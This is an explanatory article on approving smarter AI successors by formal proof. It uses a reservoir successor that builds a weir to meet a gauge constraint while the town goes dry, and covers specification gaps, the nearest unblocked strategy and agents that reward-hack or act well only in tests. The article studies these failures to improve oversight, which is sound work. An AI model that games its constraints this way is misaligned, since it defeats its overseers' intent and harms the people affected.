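# Formally certified constraints on a smarter successor: obeying the wording while defeating the intent

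## Background: approving a successor by proof

Approval by proof is a proposed way of controlling AI systems that improve themselves or build other AI systems. A system may create a more capable system, or turn itself into one, only if there is a mathematical proof that the new system will respect some stated limit. The *parent* is the system that gives the approval, or the people who designed that system. The *successor* is the new system, which may be a rewritten version of the parent. The proof covers only the limit as written, so a successor that searches through many plans may find one that satisfies the wording but defeats the purpose.

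### Why a parent would want a proof

A parent cannot vet a more capable successor by predicting what it will do. Arbital's *Vinge's Principle*, an entry in an online encyclopedia of AI alignment, illustrates this with Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer. Anyone who could predict exactly where Deep Blue would move could play at least as well by making the same moves. So programmers who write a chess program stronger than themselves can't predict its exact moves, even as they become more confident that it will win. They could in principle work through its calculations by hand, but that would take far too long to help them make a decision. Prediction is even harder for a parent, because it also doesn't know what the successor will observe.

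The parent can still reason about all the successor's actions at once. It may be able to prove a sentence that begins "whatever the successor does, in whatever situation it meets", even though the sentence predicts no particular action. Logicians call "for every" a quantifier, and Arbital's rule is that the successor's inputs, internal states and actions should appear only inside quantifiers. Benja Fallenstein and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a group that works on the theory of AI alignment, used formal proof as their model of this kind of reasoning. In their abstract, which appears in MIRI's *New report* (2015), they write that real agents are unlikely to base their behaviour entirely on proofs, but that proof seemed the best formal model then available of how a system could reason about one smarter than itself.

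The alternative to proof is testing, but a proof about every input also covers the inputs that nobody thought to test. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, grant that tests can support an estimate of how often a system fails. For example, a car that has driven a million miles without help probably fails less than once in a million miles. But this inference holds only while driving conditions resemble those in the test, and human drivers may become more aggressive around such cars once they are used to them. OpenAI spent months evaluating ChatGPT, and users found ways around its safeguards within a day of its release. A capable system might also detect features that occur only in tests and behave well only when they are present.

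### What the proof is about, and what checks it

Suppose a power company is about to hand a reservoir over to a successor, which will control the gates and pumps and can order building works. The successor's goal is to maximise revenue from electricity. A tunnel carries water to the turbines and returns it to the river downstream of a town, so water that flows past the town in the riverbed earns nothing. The *intent* of the company's engineers is that the town should have water to use.

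The engineers want the requirement to be a *side constraint*, a condition that every action must meet even when breaking it would better serve the goal. A penalty is weaker because, if they set a fine of £1,000 for each hour the town goes short, the successor will pay it whenever the diverted water earns more than £1,000 an hour.

No machine can check a proof about "water to use" until someone has put the phrase into mathematics. Between the dam and the town there is a gauge, G, and for as long as anyone remembers the engineers have judged the town's supply from it, since in an open river more flow means a higher level. So they write that the water level at G never falls below 2 metres. This is the *formal statement*, or specification. Let π be the successor's program, *M* the set of courses of events that the engineers' mathematical model of the river allows, and *h* the level at the gauge.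 The theorem they need is then:

for every *e* in *M* and every time *t*, *h*(π, *e*, *t*) ≥ 2 metres.

A formal proof is a list of lines, each of which is either an axiom or follows from earlier lines by a fixed rule. A *checker* is a program, preferably a small one, that confirms each step. Finding a proof can take enormous effort, but checking one is mechanical. This makes the scheme attractive, because the engineers don't have to trust whatever found the proof, which could be the successor itself. In *Provably Safe Systems*, Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) rely heavily on the point that cheap, reliable hardware can check a proof whether or not the AI that produced it is aligned. A *certificate* is a machine-checkable proof that the successor satisfies the formal statement, given stated assumptions.

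Amin (2026), in *A Rational Defense of Reasonable Reflection*, built a small interpreter (a program that runs other programs) that can modify its own rules, but only when the change comes with a proof that the checker Lean accepts. The proof must show that the new interpreter is a conservative extension of the old one, which means roughly that programs that already worked still give the same results. For example, the interpreter accepts a change that lets a number act as multiplication, so that (2 3 4) evaluates to 24, and (+ 1 2) still gives 3. It rejects a change that would double every numerical result before the change can take effect, because no proof of conservative extension exists. The same test applies whether a person, a language model or a blind search proposes the change.

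Most gates now in use are looser than this. Moser, Frolov and colleagues (2026), in *The Self-Improvement Problem*, describe AI pipelines in which an agent proposes an update to itself and a test suite, a reward model or an automated reviewer accepts or rejects it. They proved that no automatic gate that always reaches a decision can, for programs in general, accept every genuine improvement and nothing else. The proof constructs a candidate that runs the gate on its own code, then performs badly if the gate accepts it and well if the gate rejects it. A gate that requires a proof never accepts a candidate that fails the formal criterion, provided its proof system is sound, but it also rejects infinitely many candidates that would have been improvements. That seems acceptable for a reservoir, because the company can wait for a successor it can certify.

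### From the Gödel machine to guaranteed safe AI

The classic design of this kind is the Gödel machine, which Schmidhuber's *Gödel Machines* (2003) presented as a general problem solver that may rewrite any part of its own code. It starts with an ordinary program for acting in the world and a second program that searches for proofs. Its axioms describe the hardware, its initial code, whatever is known about the environment, and a utility function, typically the expected sum of future rewards over the rest of the machine's life. The searcher tests proposed rewrites together with candidate proofs. When it finds a proof that making a rewrite now yields more utility than leaving the code alone, the machine carries out the rewrite, which may replace the searcher as well. Leaving the code alone includes the option of finding a better rewrite later, so the proof also shows that switching now is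 better than waiting. Schmidhuber acknowledges that, by Gödel's incompleteness theorem, there are truths the axioms cannot prove, and the machine has to pass over any improvement whose value is among them.

The Gödel machine proves that a rewrite raises its expected utility, not that the rewrite respects a separate constraint, so anything its designers care about must already be in the utility function. One of Schmidhuber's sample axioms adds 3 to the total reward whenever two particular input bits are both 1, and what those bits were supposed to report about the world plays no part in the proof. Protecting the system's goals from change does not fix this. *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) showed in an idealised model that the power to self-modify is harmless exactly when an agent anticipates the effects of its modifications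 and judges them by its present utility function. "Harmless" here means that the goal is preserved, including any mistakes in how it was written.

In 2013 Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff found a more awkward problem, which arises when the successor also acts on proofs. Weaver (2013), in *Paradoxes of Rational Agency and Formal Systems That Verify Their Own Soundness*, restates it with a machine that may perform some action only once it has established a sentence A. The machine builds an assistant that reasons in the same formal system, and the assistant reports that it has proved A. To act on that report, the machine needs the principle "if A is provable in this system, then A is true". Löb's theorem blocks this because a consistent system of the relevant kind can prove that principle only for sentences it can already prove. So the machine has to fetch the assistant's proof and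 check every line, even though it can already predict that the check will succeed. This is a serious problem for a parent because it cannot collect in advance all the proofs on which a smarter successor will act.

*Working through a small tiling result* (2025) sets out a toy version of the problem that circulates among researchers. A program is asked either whether it would like some chocolate or whether it accepts another program, whose source code it can read, as its successor. It should take the chocolate and accept a wide range of successors, yet every chain of successors must go on taking the chocolate. *Loebian cooperation in the tiling agents problem* records one rule, which is to accept a candidate only with a proof that it always takes the chocolate and accepts no successor that the present program would refuse. The second condition is needed because a successor can have successors.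 In *Understanding Trust*, Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) move from agents that must prove things to agents that maximise expected utility. They credit Stuart Armstrong with noticing that Löb's theorem does not obstruct agents who reason in probabilities. The obstacle does not affect the power company either, so long as its engineers check one complete proof about the river and do not ask the successor to vouch for itself.

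Proposals from 2023 onward focus less on self-reference and more on engineering. Tegmark and Omohundro want to extend proof-carrying code, George Necula's 1990s idea of software that comes with a proof of compliance, to much of the physical world. Graphics processors would run only programs that come with a proof, and DNA synthesisers and drones would operate only with one. They call this the only path to guaranteed control, because even a superintelligent system cannot do what is provably impossible. They would reserve the writing of the specification for people, with AI helping to make it complete. They acknowledge that a requirement such as "don't drive humanity extinct" is hard to formalise, and would start with simpler ones, such as preventing anyone from gaining access to a computer without valid credentials.

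Dalrymple and colleagues, a group of seventeen that includes Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, gave the programme its most careful definition. A "guaranteed safe" system has three components: a world model, which is a mathematical description of how the system affects its surroundings; a safety specification, which defines the acceptable effects; and a verifier, which provides a guarantee that the system meets the specification relative to the model. The guarantee may be a strict proof or a bound on the probability of harm. The world model should cover every future effect that matters to the specification, erring on the side of caution where it can. The gap between what people specify and what they intend comes first in the group's list of reasons why advanced AI is dangerous. Where no single specification is adequate, they suggest using several, or a probability distribution over them.

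David Dalrymple took these ideas to Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), whose Safeguarded AI programme has a budget of £59 million. The original plan was to show that frontier AI could work in critical industries behind a "gatekeeper" that demands guarantees, and so to build agreement that powerful AI should be deployed only in this way. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explained that the agency had dropped the development of specialised AI for the workflow because frontier models were improving so fast that they would soon have most of the needed abilities. The revised thesis of May 2026, Ammann's *Safeguarded AI*, moves the £18 million set aside for that work into tools for modelling and proof, and concedes that timely international agreement on a gatekeeper has become less likely. Cybersecurity has replaced applications in areas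 such as energy grids because, according to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* programme page, events had falsified the hypothesis that high-risk AI might not be made openly available. As of December 2026, ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* funding page invites teams to build security software with machine-checked proofs, in eight-week cycles, while a separate team attacks the results. The programme ends in late 2027. The proofs it now funds concern components such as firewalls, which are much simpler to certify than a smarter successor.

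In the same interview, Dalrymple argued for proofs over tests because it is much harder for an AI system to game a checker that demands correctness in all cases than a test suite that samples a few. This is right as far as the formal statement goes, but it shifts the pressure to the specifications and the assumptions around them, which Ammann says trust comes to depend on as proofs become easier to produce.

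### The weir

In the reservoir example, the engineers check the certificate, find no fault in it, and put the successor in charge. The successor looks for ways to send more water down the tunnel. The certificate correctly rules out the obvious one, shutting the gates and letting the river run low, because that would take the level at G below 2 metres. So the successor has a contractor build a weir, a low wall across the riverbed, just downstream of the gauge. Water backs up behind the weir and keeps the level at G at 2 metres with hardly any release from the dam, because a still pool needs only a trickle to stay full. Almost no water passes the weir, which leaves the town without a supply.

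The proof is still valid. The checker made no mistake, the model describes the river and the weir accurately, and the theorem about the level at G is still true. The successor has met the constraint at every moment, but in a way that its authors did not picture. An action that satisfies the formal statement but defeats its intent, while the certificate stays valid, is a *letter-compliant violation*. It requires no malice or wish to deceive, and in this case the weir was simply cheaper than keeping the river flowing.

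The case raises two questions. The first is how far a proof protects the town against such actions. This one excluded the crudest way of taking the water, and might have excluded the weir if the property had been stated better. The second is whether the certificate makes the weir more dangerous than it would have been without one. Engineers who hold a proof that the level never drops may see less reason to send someone to check the river, and researchers disagree about how much assurance such a proof should give them.

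## What a proof of compliance covers and what it leaves out

Whatever the successor controls, the claim in its certificate has one form:

*M* ⊢ for every action *a* in *A*(π), φ(*a*).

As before, π is the successor's program, and *A*(π) is the set of actions it can take. φ (phi) is the formal statement, and φ(*a*) means that action *a*, with all its effects, complies. *M*, which stood for the engineers' model of the river, now stands for everything the proof assumes about the world. The sign ⊢ means that what comes after it follows logically from what comes before. The certificate therefore proves that if *M* is true, no action open to the successor breaks φ.

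Jackson (1997), in *The meaning of requirements*, gave a formula of the same kind for ordinary software and used a lift as an example. The customer wants the car to stop level with a floor, but the control program can only switch a motor and read sensors, so facts about the lift are needed to connect these to the car's position. A rising car trips the floor's sensor 8.25 inches below the floor and coasts up another 8 inches after the motor cuts out. A program that cuts the motor as soon as the sensor comes on will therefore stop the car a quarter of an inch below the floor. In the notation above, the two facts belong to *M*, the program is π, and φ is the condition that the car stops within a quarter of an inch of the floor.

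That proof is sound, but passengers may still fail to get out where they want. If φ doesn't require the doors to open, a program that stops at the right floor and keeps the doors shut complies with φ but strands everyone inside. This is a *specification gap*, where φ permits actions that violate the intent. If the brakes wear out and the car coasts 14 inches instead of 8, *M* is false and the car overshoots. This is a *model gap*, a difference between the world and the model that the proof assumes. The fault may also lie in the *trusted base*, which is the checker, compiler, runtime and hardware that must work correctly for the certificate to be reliable. If a faulty compiler produces machine code that ignores the sensor, the lift isn't running the program that the proof covers.

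Failures fall into two kinds, depending on whether φ held in the world. If φ held and the outcome still defeated the intent, the failure is a specification gap, because the successor obeyed the constraint as written. If φ did not hold, either an assumption in *M* was false or the trusted base failed, because valid reasoning from true assumptions can't reach a false conclusion.

A failure is a letter-compliant violation only if φ held. This is the only kind of failure that perfect engineering would not prevent. The lift could still stop with its doors shut even if the checker were flawless and the model of the building were exact.

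### Statements that are too weak

Sorting gives a small example of a specification gap. Amster, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *claimcheck*, take a requirement to sort a list and a specification that the output must be in increasing order:

for every list *x*, sort(*x*) is in order.

A program that always returns an empty list satisfies a specification that only requires the output to be in order, because an empty list has no items in the wrong order. The specification doesn't require the output to contain the same items as the input. *Week 7*, a chapter of an online course on Lean, includes both conditions and shows that neither is enough alone. Reversing 3, 1, 2 gives 2, 1, 3, which keeps all the items but isn't in order. Together, the two conditions allow exactly one output for each list of numbers, so the specification gap is empty in this case.

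A verifier can't detect a missing condition, because it receives the specification and the program, not the original request. Amster and colleagues use a test set that includes 182 defective examples in the programming language Dafny. Each was deliberately damaged in its English description, its formal contract, or both its contract and its code, and Dafny verifies all 182. In one, the description specifies removing the first element of an array, while the contract specifies removing the last. Such errors also occur by accident. Amster and colleagues report that another team reviewed the specifications in its own benchmark by hand and found about a tenth too weak and a further sixth badly translated from the task.

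A statement can also be too strong. *Verus-SpecGym* (2026), a test of how well AI agents write specifications, defines a faithful specification as one that accepts exactly the behaviour that the informal problem allows. If the specification is too strong, a correct program may fail to verify, and if it is too weak, a verifier may certify an incorrect one. These errors have very different consequences for a parent, which loses an improvement if it rejects a good successor but lets the wrong successor through with a valid certificate if the statement is too weak.

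Competent people write weak statements partly because strong ones are hard to express. Computer Things' *Three ways formally verified code can go wrong in practice* (2025) discusses several verified versions of leftpad, a function that pads text to a given width. Users want the result to line up on the screen, but the proofs cover only the number of characters in the string. The right number usually aligns the text, but it can fail to in scripts where several characters combine into one visible letter. Nobody has an easy way to write "people will see these lines as aligned" in logic, since alignment can depend even on the font.

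### A compression library with a proof

Lean-zip has a specification gap of the same kind in a program of realistic size. Leonardo de Moura, the chief architect of Lean, described its origin in *When AI Writes the World’s Software, Who Verifies It?* (2026). In an experiment that Kim Morrison ran at the Lean Focused Research Organization, Claude converted the widely used compression library zlib into Lean with very little human guidance. The new version passed zlib's existing tests. Claude then proved a theorem about it:

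for every file *d* smaller than 1 gigabyte and every compression level *k*, decompress(compress(*d*, *k*)) = *d*.

The size limit is a by-product of how Claude built the proof. By June 2026, slides from Lean's developers showed a version in which the caller chooses the limit.

The theorem rules out data loss, which is what people most need from a compressor, but it doesn't require any compression. Let compress(*d*, *k*) = *d* and decompress(*x*) = *x*. Then decompress(compress(*d*, *k*)) = decompress(*d*) = *d*, so two functions that return their input unchanged satisfy the theorem, with either form of the size limit. Bucev and Kunčak (2022), in *Formally Verified Quite OK Image Format*, raised the same counterexample against their own verified image compressor. They concluded that their proof established that the program never loses data, but could not establish that it follows the image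 format.

Lean-zip does compress files, and its tests are evidence of that, because a function that does nothing can't read a file that ordinary zlib has compressed. But repairing the theorem is difficult. Proving that the output follows the zlib format would not be enough, since the format allows data to be stored uncompressed. Nor can anyone prove that the output is always shorter than the input. There are fewer short files than long ones, so a method that shortened every file would have to turn two different files into the same output, and no decompressor could restore both. Users want typical files to shrink, but stating that formally requires a definition of a typical file.

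De Moura wrote in the same essay that "A proof cannot be gamed", because it covers all inputs. This is true once φ and the program are fixed, because no input within the size limit will make a correctly running lean-zip lose data. But a system rewarded for any program with a proof of the round trip could game the choice of program by submitting the compressor and decompressor that do nothing. De Moura does expect writing specifications to become the central skill in engineering as AI takes over the rest.

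Proofs already take little enough effort for that shift to begin. ImperialViolet's *We have proof automation now* (2026) describes how language models took about 20 minutes to prove four properties of a decoding table in a decompressor for another format. The blog's author points out that once the statement is correct, it matters that a proof exists, but its contents hardly matter.

### Faults underneath the proof

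*Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes an attempt in April 2026 to break lean-zip by fuzzing, which means running a program on huge numbers of random or malformed inputs. A Claude agent carried out the attack. It was given the code without the theorems and documentation, in case it gave up early on learning that the code was verified. Over about 19 hours, 16 fuzzers ran the program 105,823,818 times and found no memory errors in the verified code. Such errors, in which a program reads or writes outside the memory set aside for it, have been a problem in the original zlib for decades.

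The fuzzers found two bugs elsewhere. One was in Lean's runtime, the supporting code on which every Lean program depends. To store *n* bytes, the runtime requests *n* + 24 bytes of memory, but it computes the sum in 64 bits. When *n* is the largest number that fits in 64 bits, the sum wraps round to 23. A malicious 156-byte file could make the runtime set aside 23 bytes and try to read an enormous amount of data into them. The flaw affected every version of Lean 4 up to that date. The runtime is part of the trusted base, because anyone who relies on a verified Lean program assumes that the runtime works.

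The other bug crashed the program. Lean-zip's archive reader took a size from the file's header and requested that much memory without checking it against the actual file, so a header that declared several exabytes made the machine run out of memory. Every theorem remained true during the crash because none covered the archive reader. The crash was therefore a failure of specification, caused by a missing statement rather than a badly worded one.

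These results are good evidence that proof works where people apply it. The blog post compares them with an earlier study that fuzzed CompCert, a verified C compiler, and found bugs in the unverified front end but none in the verified optimisation passes. The results are not evidence that φ was the right statement to prove, because the fuzzers looked for crashes and memory errors, and a compressor that does nothing would have had even fewer of those.

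A fault in the trusted base can let through a false proof, which is worse than crashing a program. In September 2026, the security company Trail of Bits gave an example in *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin*, a short piece of code that Lean 4.33.1 accepted as a proof of the theorem. Mathematicians took more than 350 years to prove it, and Anthropic's genuine formal proof takes 13 million lines of Lean.

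The trick uses a function that extracts a slice of text. For a one-byte slice at an astronomically distant position, the function's logical definition in Lean gives an empty string, but its compiled code returned the whole original text. Trail of Bits had Lean evaluate the same slice both ways, which produced one proof that the slice was empty and another that it was "a truly marvelous proof". Together, the two proofs imply that an empty string equals a non-empty one, and any statement follows from that contradiction, including Fermat's Last Theorem.

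The proof used a Lean command called native_decide, which runs compiled code and adds the result as an axiom. That axiom was false, but Lean's kernel, the core of its proof checker, correctly derived the theorem from it. Anyone who listed the proof's axioms would have seen the extra one. Lean's developers merged a fix for the memory-safety part of the problem about three hours after the report and removed the remaining mismatch within five days.

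A parent therefore needs to check which axioms a certificate rests on, as well as whether Lean accepts it. A gate that checked only for Lean's acceptance would have passed the Fermat proof and, by the same trick, a certificate for any successor. The danger is greatest when the successor supplies its own proof, since a short false proof may take far less work than a long true one. Lean's developers encourage people to write independent kernels, because disagreements between them expose bugs. Comparing kernels would not by itself have caught the Fermat proof, however, because the kernel's reasoning in that proof was correct.

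### Assumptions about the world

In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds distinguished four levels: properties, which are what should always or never be true; a specification, which describes what the system does; an implementation, which does it; and reality, which is what people care about. Each level differs substantially from the next. A proof shows that the implementation meets the specification, provided the trusted base works. It doesn't show that the specification captures the properties people wanted, or that the implementation will have the expected effects in reality.

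Hatfield-Dodds objected that the "guaranteed safe" scheme of Dalrymple and colleagues shifts the problem rather than solving it, because someone still has to show that the world model matches the world, and might do better to ask directly what could go wrong and why. Hatfield-Dodds also thought that the proof of safety Tegmark and Omohundro want for DNA synthesisers would require something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology, since nobody knows what all the DNA in humans does. Even a proof about a neural network alone rests on a false assumption if it treats the network's numbers as exact real numbers, because the network computes with rounded ones.

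This is a fair objection to anyone who offers the scheme as a complete solution. But moving the problem can still help, because people can test assumptions one at a time once they have written them down. For example, an engineer can measure every month how far a lift coasts. *M* also doesn't have to describe everything, and a lift's model can leave out the weather. Dalrymple and colleagues note that the right level of detail depends on the specification and on where people use the system.

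An *M* that stays true around a capable successor is much harder to write. Jackson warned that any general statement about the physical world may have an unlimited number of exceptions. He added that the assumptions must describe the world as it will be once the system is running, and that the system may change that world in ways that are hard to predict. This is a minor worry for a lift, but a successor that can order building works may alter the river that its certificate describes.

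### The weir, the gauge and other border cases

The weir is a letter-compliant violation because the engineers wrote φ about the level at the gauge. Suppose they had instead written φ about the flow of water past the town, and had put into *M* their old rule that a level of 2 metres means enough flow. The proof would then show that the successor keeps the level up and, by that rule, the flow as well. The weir would make both the rule and φ false, so the failure would be a model gap. The town would be just as dry, and the engineers would still have made the mistake of treating level as a sign of flow, but in *M* instead of in φ.

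A broken gauge can also lead to either a model gap or a letter-compliant violation, depending on what φ refers to. Suppose the gauge sticks at 2.3 metres and the successor, relying on the reading, lets the river run low. If φ is about the water level, this is a model gap, because φ is false and the proof wrongly assumed that the reading matches the level. If φ is about the reading, the stuck gauge satisfies it, and letting the river run low is a letter-compliant violation. The classification is the same whether rust or the successor jammed the gauge, although a successor that jams gauges is much more worrying.

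Engineers meet the same ambiguity in ordinary products. In *From Worlds to Machines*, van Lamsweerde discusses a car that releases its handbrake when the engine speeds up, which normally happens because the driver wants to set off. But the engine also speeds up when the air conditioning starts, so a controller that follows its specification perfectly could release the brake on a parked car. Computer Things describes a method of searching a sorted list that people proved correct for integers of any size, but on real machines a large enough sum overflows. They may have proved the wrong property or relied on the false assumption that integers never overflow.

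Where the engineers put such a shortcut still matters. If the link between level and flow is an assumption in *M*, the company can monitor it with a separate flow meter below the gauge and stop the successor when the two readings are inconsistent. If the link is built into φ, nobody has listed it as something to monitor, and a monitor that checks only φ will show full compliance even when the town has no water.

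## Why forbidding one plan leads a search to its nearest permitted substitute

Once the town has run dry, the engineers will want to add a condition to φ that rules out the weir. Eliezer Yudkowsky has argued that such repairs fail in a predictable way, because a search whose chosen plan is forbidden tends to move to a very similar plan that the ban doesn't cover. This substitute is called the *nearest unblocked strategy*.

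### The happiness example

Yudkowsky's Arbital article *Nearest unblocked strategy* describes a hypothetical AI whose goal is to produce human happiness. At first it tells jokes, organises files and helps landladies take out the rubbish. As it becomes more capable, it considers more plans, including giving people heroin. The programmers notice in time and subtract 100 units of utility for any event in which the AI administers heroin, so it turns to cocaine. They penalise a whole list of drugs, and it starts planning research into a drug that isn't on the list. With some effort, they define a category that covers any psychoactive drug the AI forces on people, so it plans to build a separate machine to administer heroin. When they penalise that too, it plans to pay humans to do it. They extend the penalty to involuntary drugging by anyone, worded so that psychiatric hospitals can stay open,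 and the AI plans an advertising campaign to persuade people to take heroin voluntarily.

After the programmers add a penalty on persuasion, the AI goes back to taking out the rubbish and nothing seems wrong. Later it becomes so capable that the programmers can no longer edit its goal. It discovers only after this that it could alter people's brains to produce extreme levels of natural opiates, and look after their twitching bodies.

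In symbols, let U₁ be the AI's first utility function and X₁ the plan that maximises it. The programmers dislike X₁, so they subtract a penalty P₁ that covers it:

U₂ = U₁ − P₁.

For a while, the best plan under U₂ is acceptable. When more plans become available, the best one is X₂, which resembles X₁ but differs just enough to escape P₁. The programmers write P₂, and the cycle repeats. Good behaviour after a patch shows only that the AI has not yet found a plan that scores higher than helping with the rubbish.

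A search can arrive at a plan similar to the forbidden one without selecting for similarity. Stuart Armstrong explains why in *Nearest unblocked strategy versus learning patches*. The AI was attempting the forbidden plan, so that plan probably scored highly, and other plans close to it are likely to score highly too. If an unrelated plan scored higher than these, the AI would choose it instead. People do something similar. Arbital notes that when a government outlaws a profitable practice, businesses often move to one that barely stays within the letter of the law. A reader of Armstrong's post mentioned Eurisko, a program by Douglas Lenat that several times found a nearby strategy after the rules of a naval wargame changed.

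### Three preconditions

Yudkowsky doesn't claim that every ban produces a harmful substitute. The entry gives three conditions under which people should expect one.

One condition is that the system picks plans for their consequences, or runs some other search that can reach a similar plan for the same reason. Suppose an old controller at the dam works the gates by a fixed timetable. If the engineers delete the entry that shuts the gates on Sunday night, the gates stay open that night. The controller doesn't try Monday morning instead, because it never shut the gates in order to gain anything. Even a search that is bad at reaching its goal can find a substitute, though. In an example from Arbital, an early chess program keeps throwing its queen onto the right edge of the board for some strange reason. If its programmers forbid that, it may well throw the queen onto the left edge for the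 same reason.

The domain must also be too rich for anyone to be sure they have described all the relevant neighbours of the forbidden plan. Tic-tac-toe isn't rich enough. A program barred from the centre can't find another square that does the same job, because the centre lies on four of the eight winning lines, while a corner lies on three and a side square on two. Anyone can confirm this by checking the other eight squares.

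A computer's file system can offer many routes to the same answer. *Maco-RL* (2026) describes training language-model agents on programming tasks when copies of the reference solution were still on the machine. The models recovered it from the version history, build folders, copies of the source code, packaged archives and a package manager's cache. A ban on any one of these routes would have left the others open. In one early run, the models exploited such leaks in 12.33% of all attempts at one group of tasks, and in 42.84% of the attempts that earned a reward. The developers removed the leaks they had identified.

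The physical world offers still more substitutes. In *Extinction Risks from AI*, Kovarik, van Merwijk and Mattsson (2024) set out an argument that restrictions on what an agent may do will, by default, fail against a sufficiently powerful one. It can work through people, build tools or copies of itself, dismantle whatever enforces the restriction, or do something its designers did not foresee. They take no position on the argument's larger conclusion about human extinction, but point out that a model with none of these openings can't be used to test it. The successor in the weir example used two of them, since it hired a contractor and chose a plan the engineers had not foreseen.

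The remaining condition is that nobody can state exactly what they value in the domain. Chess doesn't meet this condition, because its rules define checkmate exactly. Nobody has to keep patching a chess program's definition of winning, even though the game is far too large to enumerate and good players are often unsure which move is best. Sorting a list of numbers also avoids the problem, because people can define the correct output exactly. Most things people care about are harder to define. Arbital's example is "poisonous", which is one word to a person, although the set of poisonous molecules has a very complicated boundary. If "harmful to the town" is like that, a few bans won't be enough to define it.

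People usually generalise from a prohibition. As one reader objected to Armstrong, a child whose grandfather shouts at him for breaking a white vase doesn't conclude that he may break other things. Armstrong wanted to know whether an AI could learn this way from its patches. Given "don't break vases" and "don't vacuum the cat", it might ideally infer even "don't imprison small children". Yudkowsky doubted that examples labelled by people would cover enough of the possibilities. A formal proof doesn't generalise this way, because a theorem about the level at G implies nothing about the flow at the town unless someone has written the connection into it.

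A proof removes part of the difficulty with rich domains, because the theorem covers every plan that would lower the river at the gauge and the engineers don't have to list them. But it doesn't show that every harmful plan lowers the river at the gauge. If the engineers could define harm to the town exactly, they could demand a proof that the successor never causes it, which would rule out every harmful plan within their model of the river. The most important condition for a certified successor is therefore whether anyone can say exactly what the constraint is for.

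### The reservoir in numbers

Suppose that the successor's plans earn the amounts below, and that no plan that leaves the town with enough water earns more than 70.

| Plan | Revenue | Level at the gauge | Flow past the gauge | Town |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hold the water back | 100 | below 2 metres | almost none | dry |
| Build the weir | 98 | 2 metres | a trickle | dry |
| Add a pumped loop to the weir | 95 | 2 metres | the required minimum | dry |
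| Release water honestly | 70 | 2 metres or more | the required minimum or more | supplied |

The original φ constrains only the water level, so it forbids the first plan but permits the weir, which the successor chooses. Building the weir and letting through the trickle of water that keeps the pool full loses only 2 of the 100. The engineers then patch φ to require a minimum flow past the gauge as well. The successor keeps the weir and installs a pump that takes water from the pool just below the gauge and returns it to the river just above, so the same water passes the gauge repeatedly. Running the pump loses another 3. The successor now satisfies both conditions, so a proof that it always will is as valid as the first certificate was.

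The engineers can't stop there. Let *F* be the set of plans that satisfy the constraint in its current form, and let *v*(*x*) be the revenue from plan *x*. The successor chooses the plan *x* in *F* with the highest revenue. Suppose *F* still contains a harmful plan *y* with *v*(*y*) > 70. Then

*v*(*x*) ≥ *v*(*y*) > 70.

No harmless plan earns more than 70, so *x* must be harmful. The successor will release water honestly only when the constraint excludes every harmful plan that earns more than 70. Excluding the thousand highest-earning harmful plans isn't enough if one that earns 71 remains.

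The number of patches needed depends partly on how broad they are. A ban on weirs excludes only weirs, while a minimum flow also excludes every other way of keeping still water at the gauge. The number also depends on the 70 that honest release earns. If the company fitted a turbine to the dam's river outlet, so that honest release earned 96, the loop would no longer be worth building. No third patch would then be needed unless another permitted plan that harmed the town earned more than 96. Arbital draws the more general lesson that an AI should choose among plans that people have approved, instead of among all conceivable plans except the banned ones.

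Each patch lowers the successor's revenue, from 100 to 98 to 95, without helping the town. Liu, Mou and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society*, found a similar pattern when they trained language models on 72 simulated systems of rules. They based 32 of these on real regulations, after removing the amendments that had closed known loopholes. The models wrote plans to score as high as possible under the rules. Whenever a plan exploited a loophole, the training system added a patch in ordinary language, and later plans that violated a patch earned no reward.

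In five of the environments based on real regulations, Liu and colleagues extended the training from 10 rounds to 100. Scores mostly peaked early, but the number of loopholes kept growing. In the environments for drug patents and credit cards, later plans kept the same mechanism and adapted to the wording of the patches. This is good evidence that patching can go on for a long time without preventing the harm. It's weaker evidence that patching must fail, because many of the automatically written patches addressed the visible form of an exploit but not its mechanism. A further limitation is that another language model simulated the institutions and scored the plans.

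### From a penalty to a proved constraint

The programmers in the happiness example used penalties, whereas the power company has a proof. If there were no weir or loop to turn to, a fine of 50 would stop the successor from holding the water back, because doing so earns only 30 more than honest release. But if the price of electricity doubled, the difference would be 60 and the successor would pay the fine.

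If the certificate is sound and its assumptions hold, the proof rules the plan out whatever electricity costs, but it rules out only what its wording covers. Once the weir is available, a fine of 3 keeps the successor from holding the water back just as well as the proof does, because holding it back would then be worth 97 and using the weir is worth 98. At those prices, a stricter ban wouldn't change the choice, since the successor already prefers a plan that the ban doesn't cover. Liu and colleagues tested stronger penalties by multiplying the negative terms in their scoring rules by factors from 0 to 20. Larger penalties delayed the first successful loophole, but even at 20 times the normal size, the model still found most of the historical loopholes.

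### Edge instantiation and its relatives

Yudkowsky describes a related tendency that occurs even without a ban. According to Arbital's *Edge instantiation*, most utility functions that people might write down or teach will have their maximum at an extreme edge of the solution space. The people who asked for the result would see it as a very unnatural case of what they wanted, or as something else entirely. Bill Hibbard once suggested giving AIs the goal of making humans smile. Yudkowsky replied that such an AI would fill all the space it could ever reach with molecule-sized smiley faces, because making each smile as small as possible allows for the most smiles.

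The entry credits the computer scientist Stuart Russell with the general principle that maximising some features of a solution tends to push the unconstrained ones to extreme values. The original φ constrains the level at the gauge but not the flow, so the flow drops to a trickle. The patched version constrains the flow at the gauge but not at the town, so the flow at the town drops to almost nothing.

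*Edge instantiation* describes where the best plan lies, and the nearest unblocked strategy is where the search goes after a ban. Either can occur without the other. The tiny smiley faces are a case of edge instantiation that doesn't depend on any earlier ban. In Armstrong's example, a cleaning robot forbidden to break white vases breaks a blue one, which is close to the forbidden plan but not at all extreme. The two often occur together, though. An AI asked to fill a cauldron may flood the workshop, and if its owner then forbids it to move more than 50 kilograms of material, it may build other machines to do the moving.

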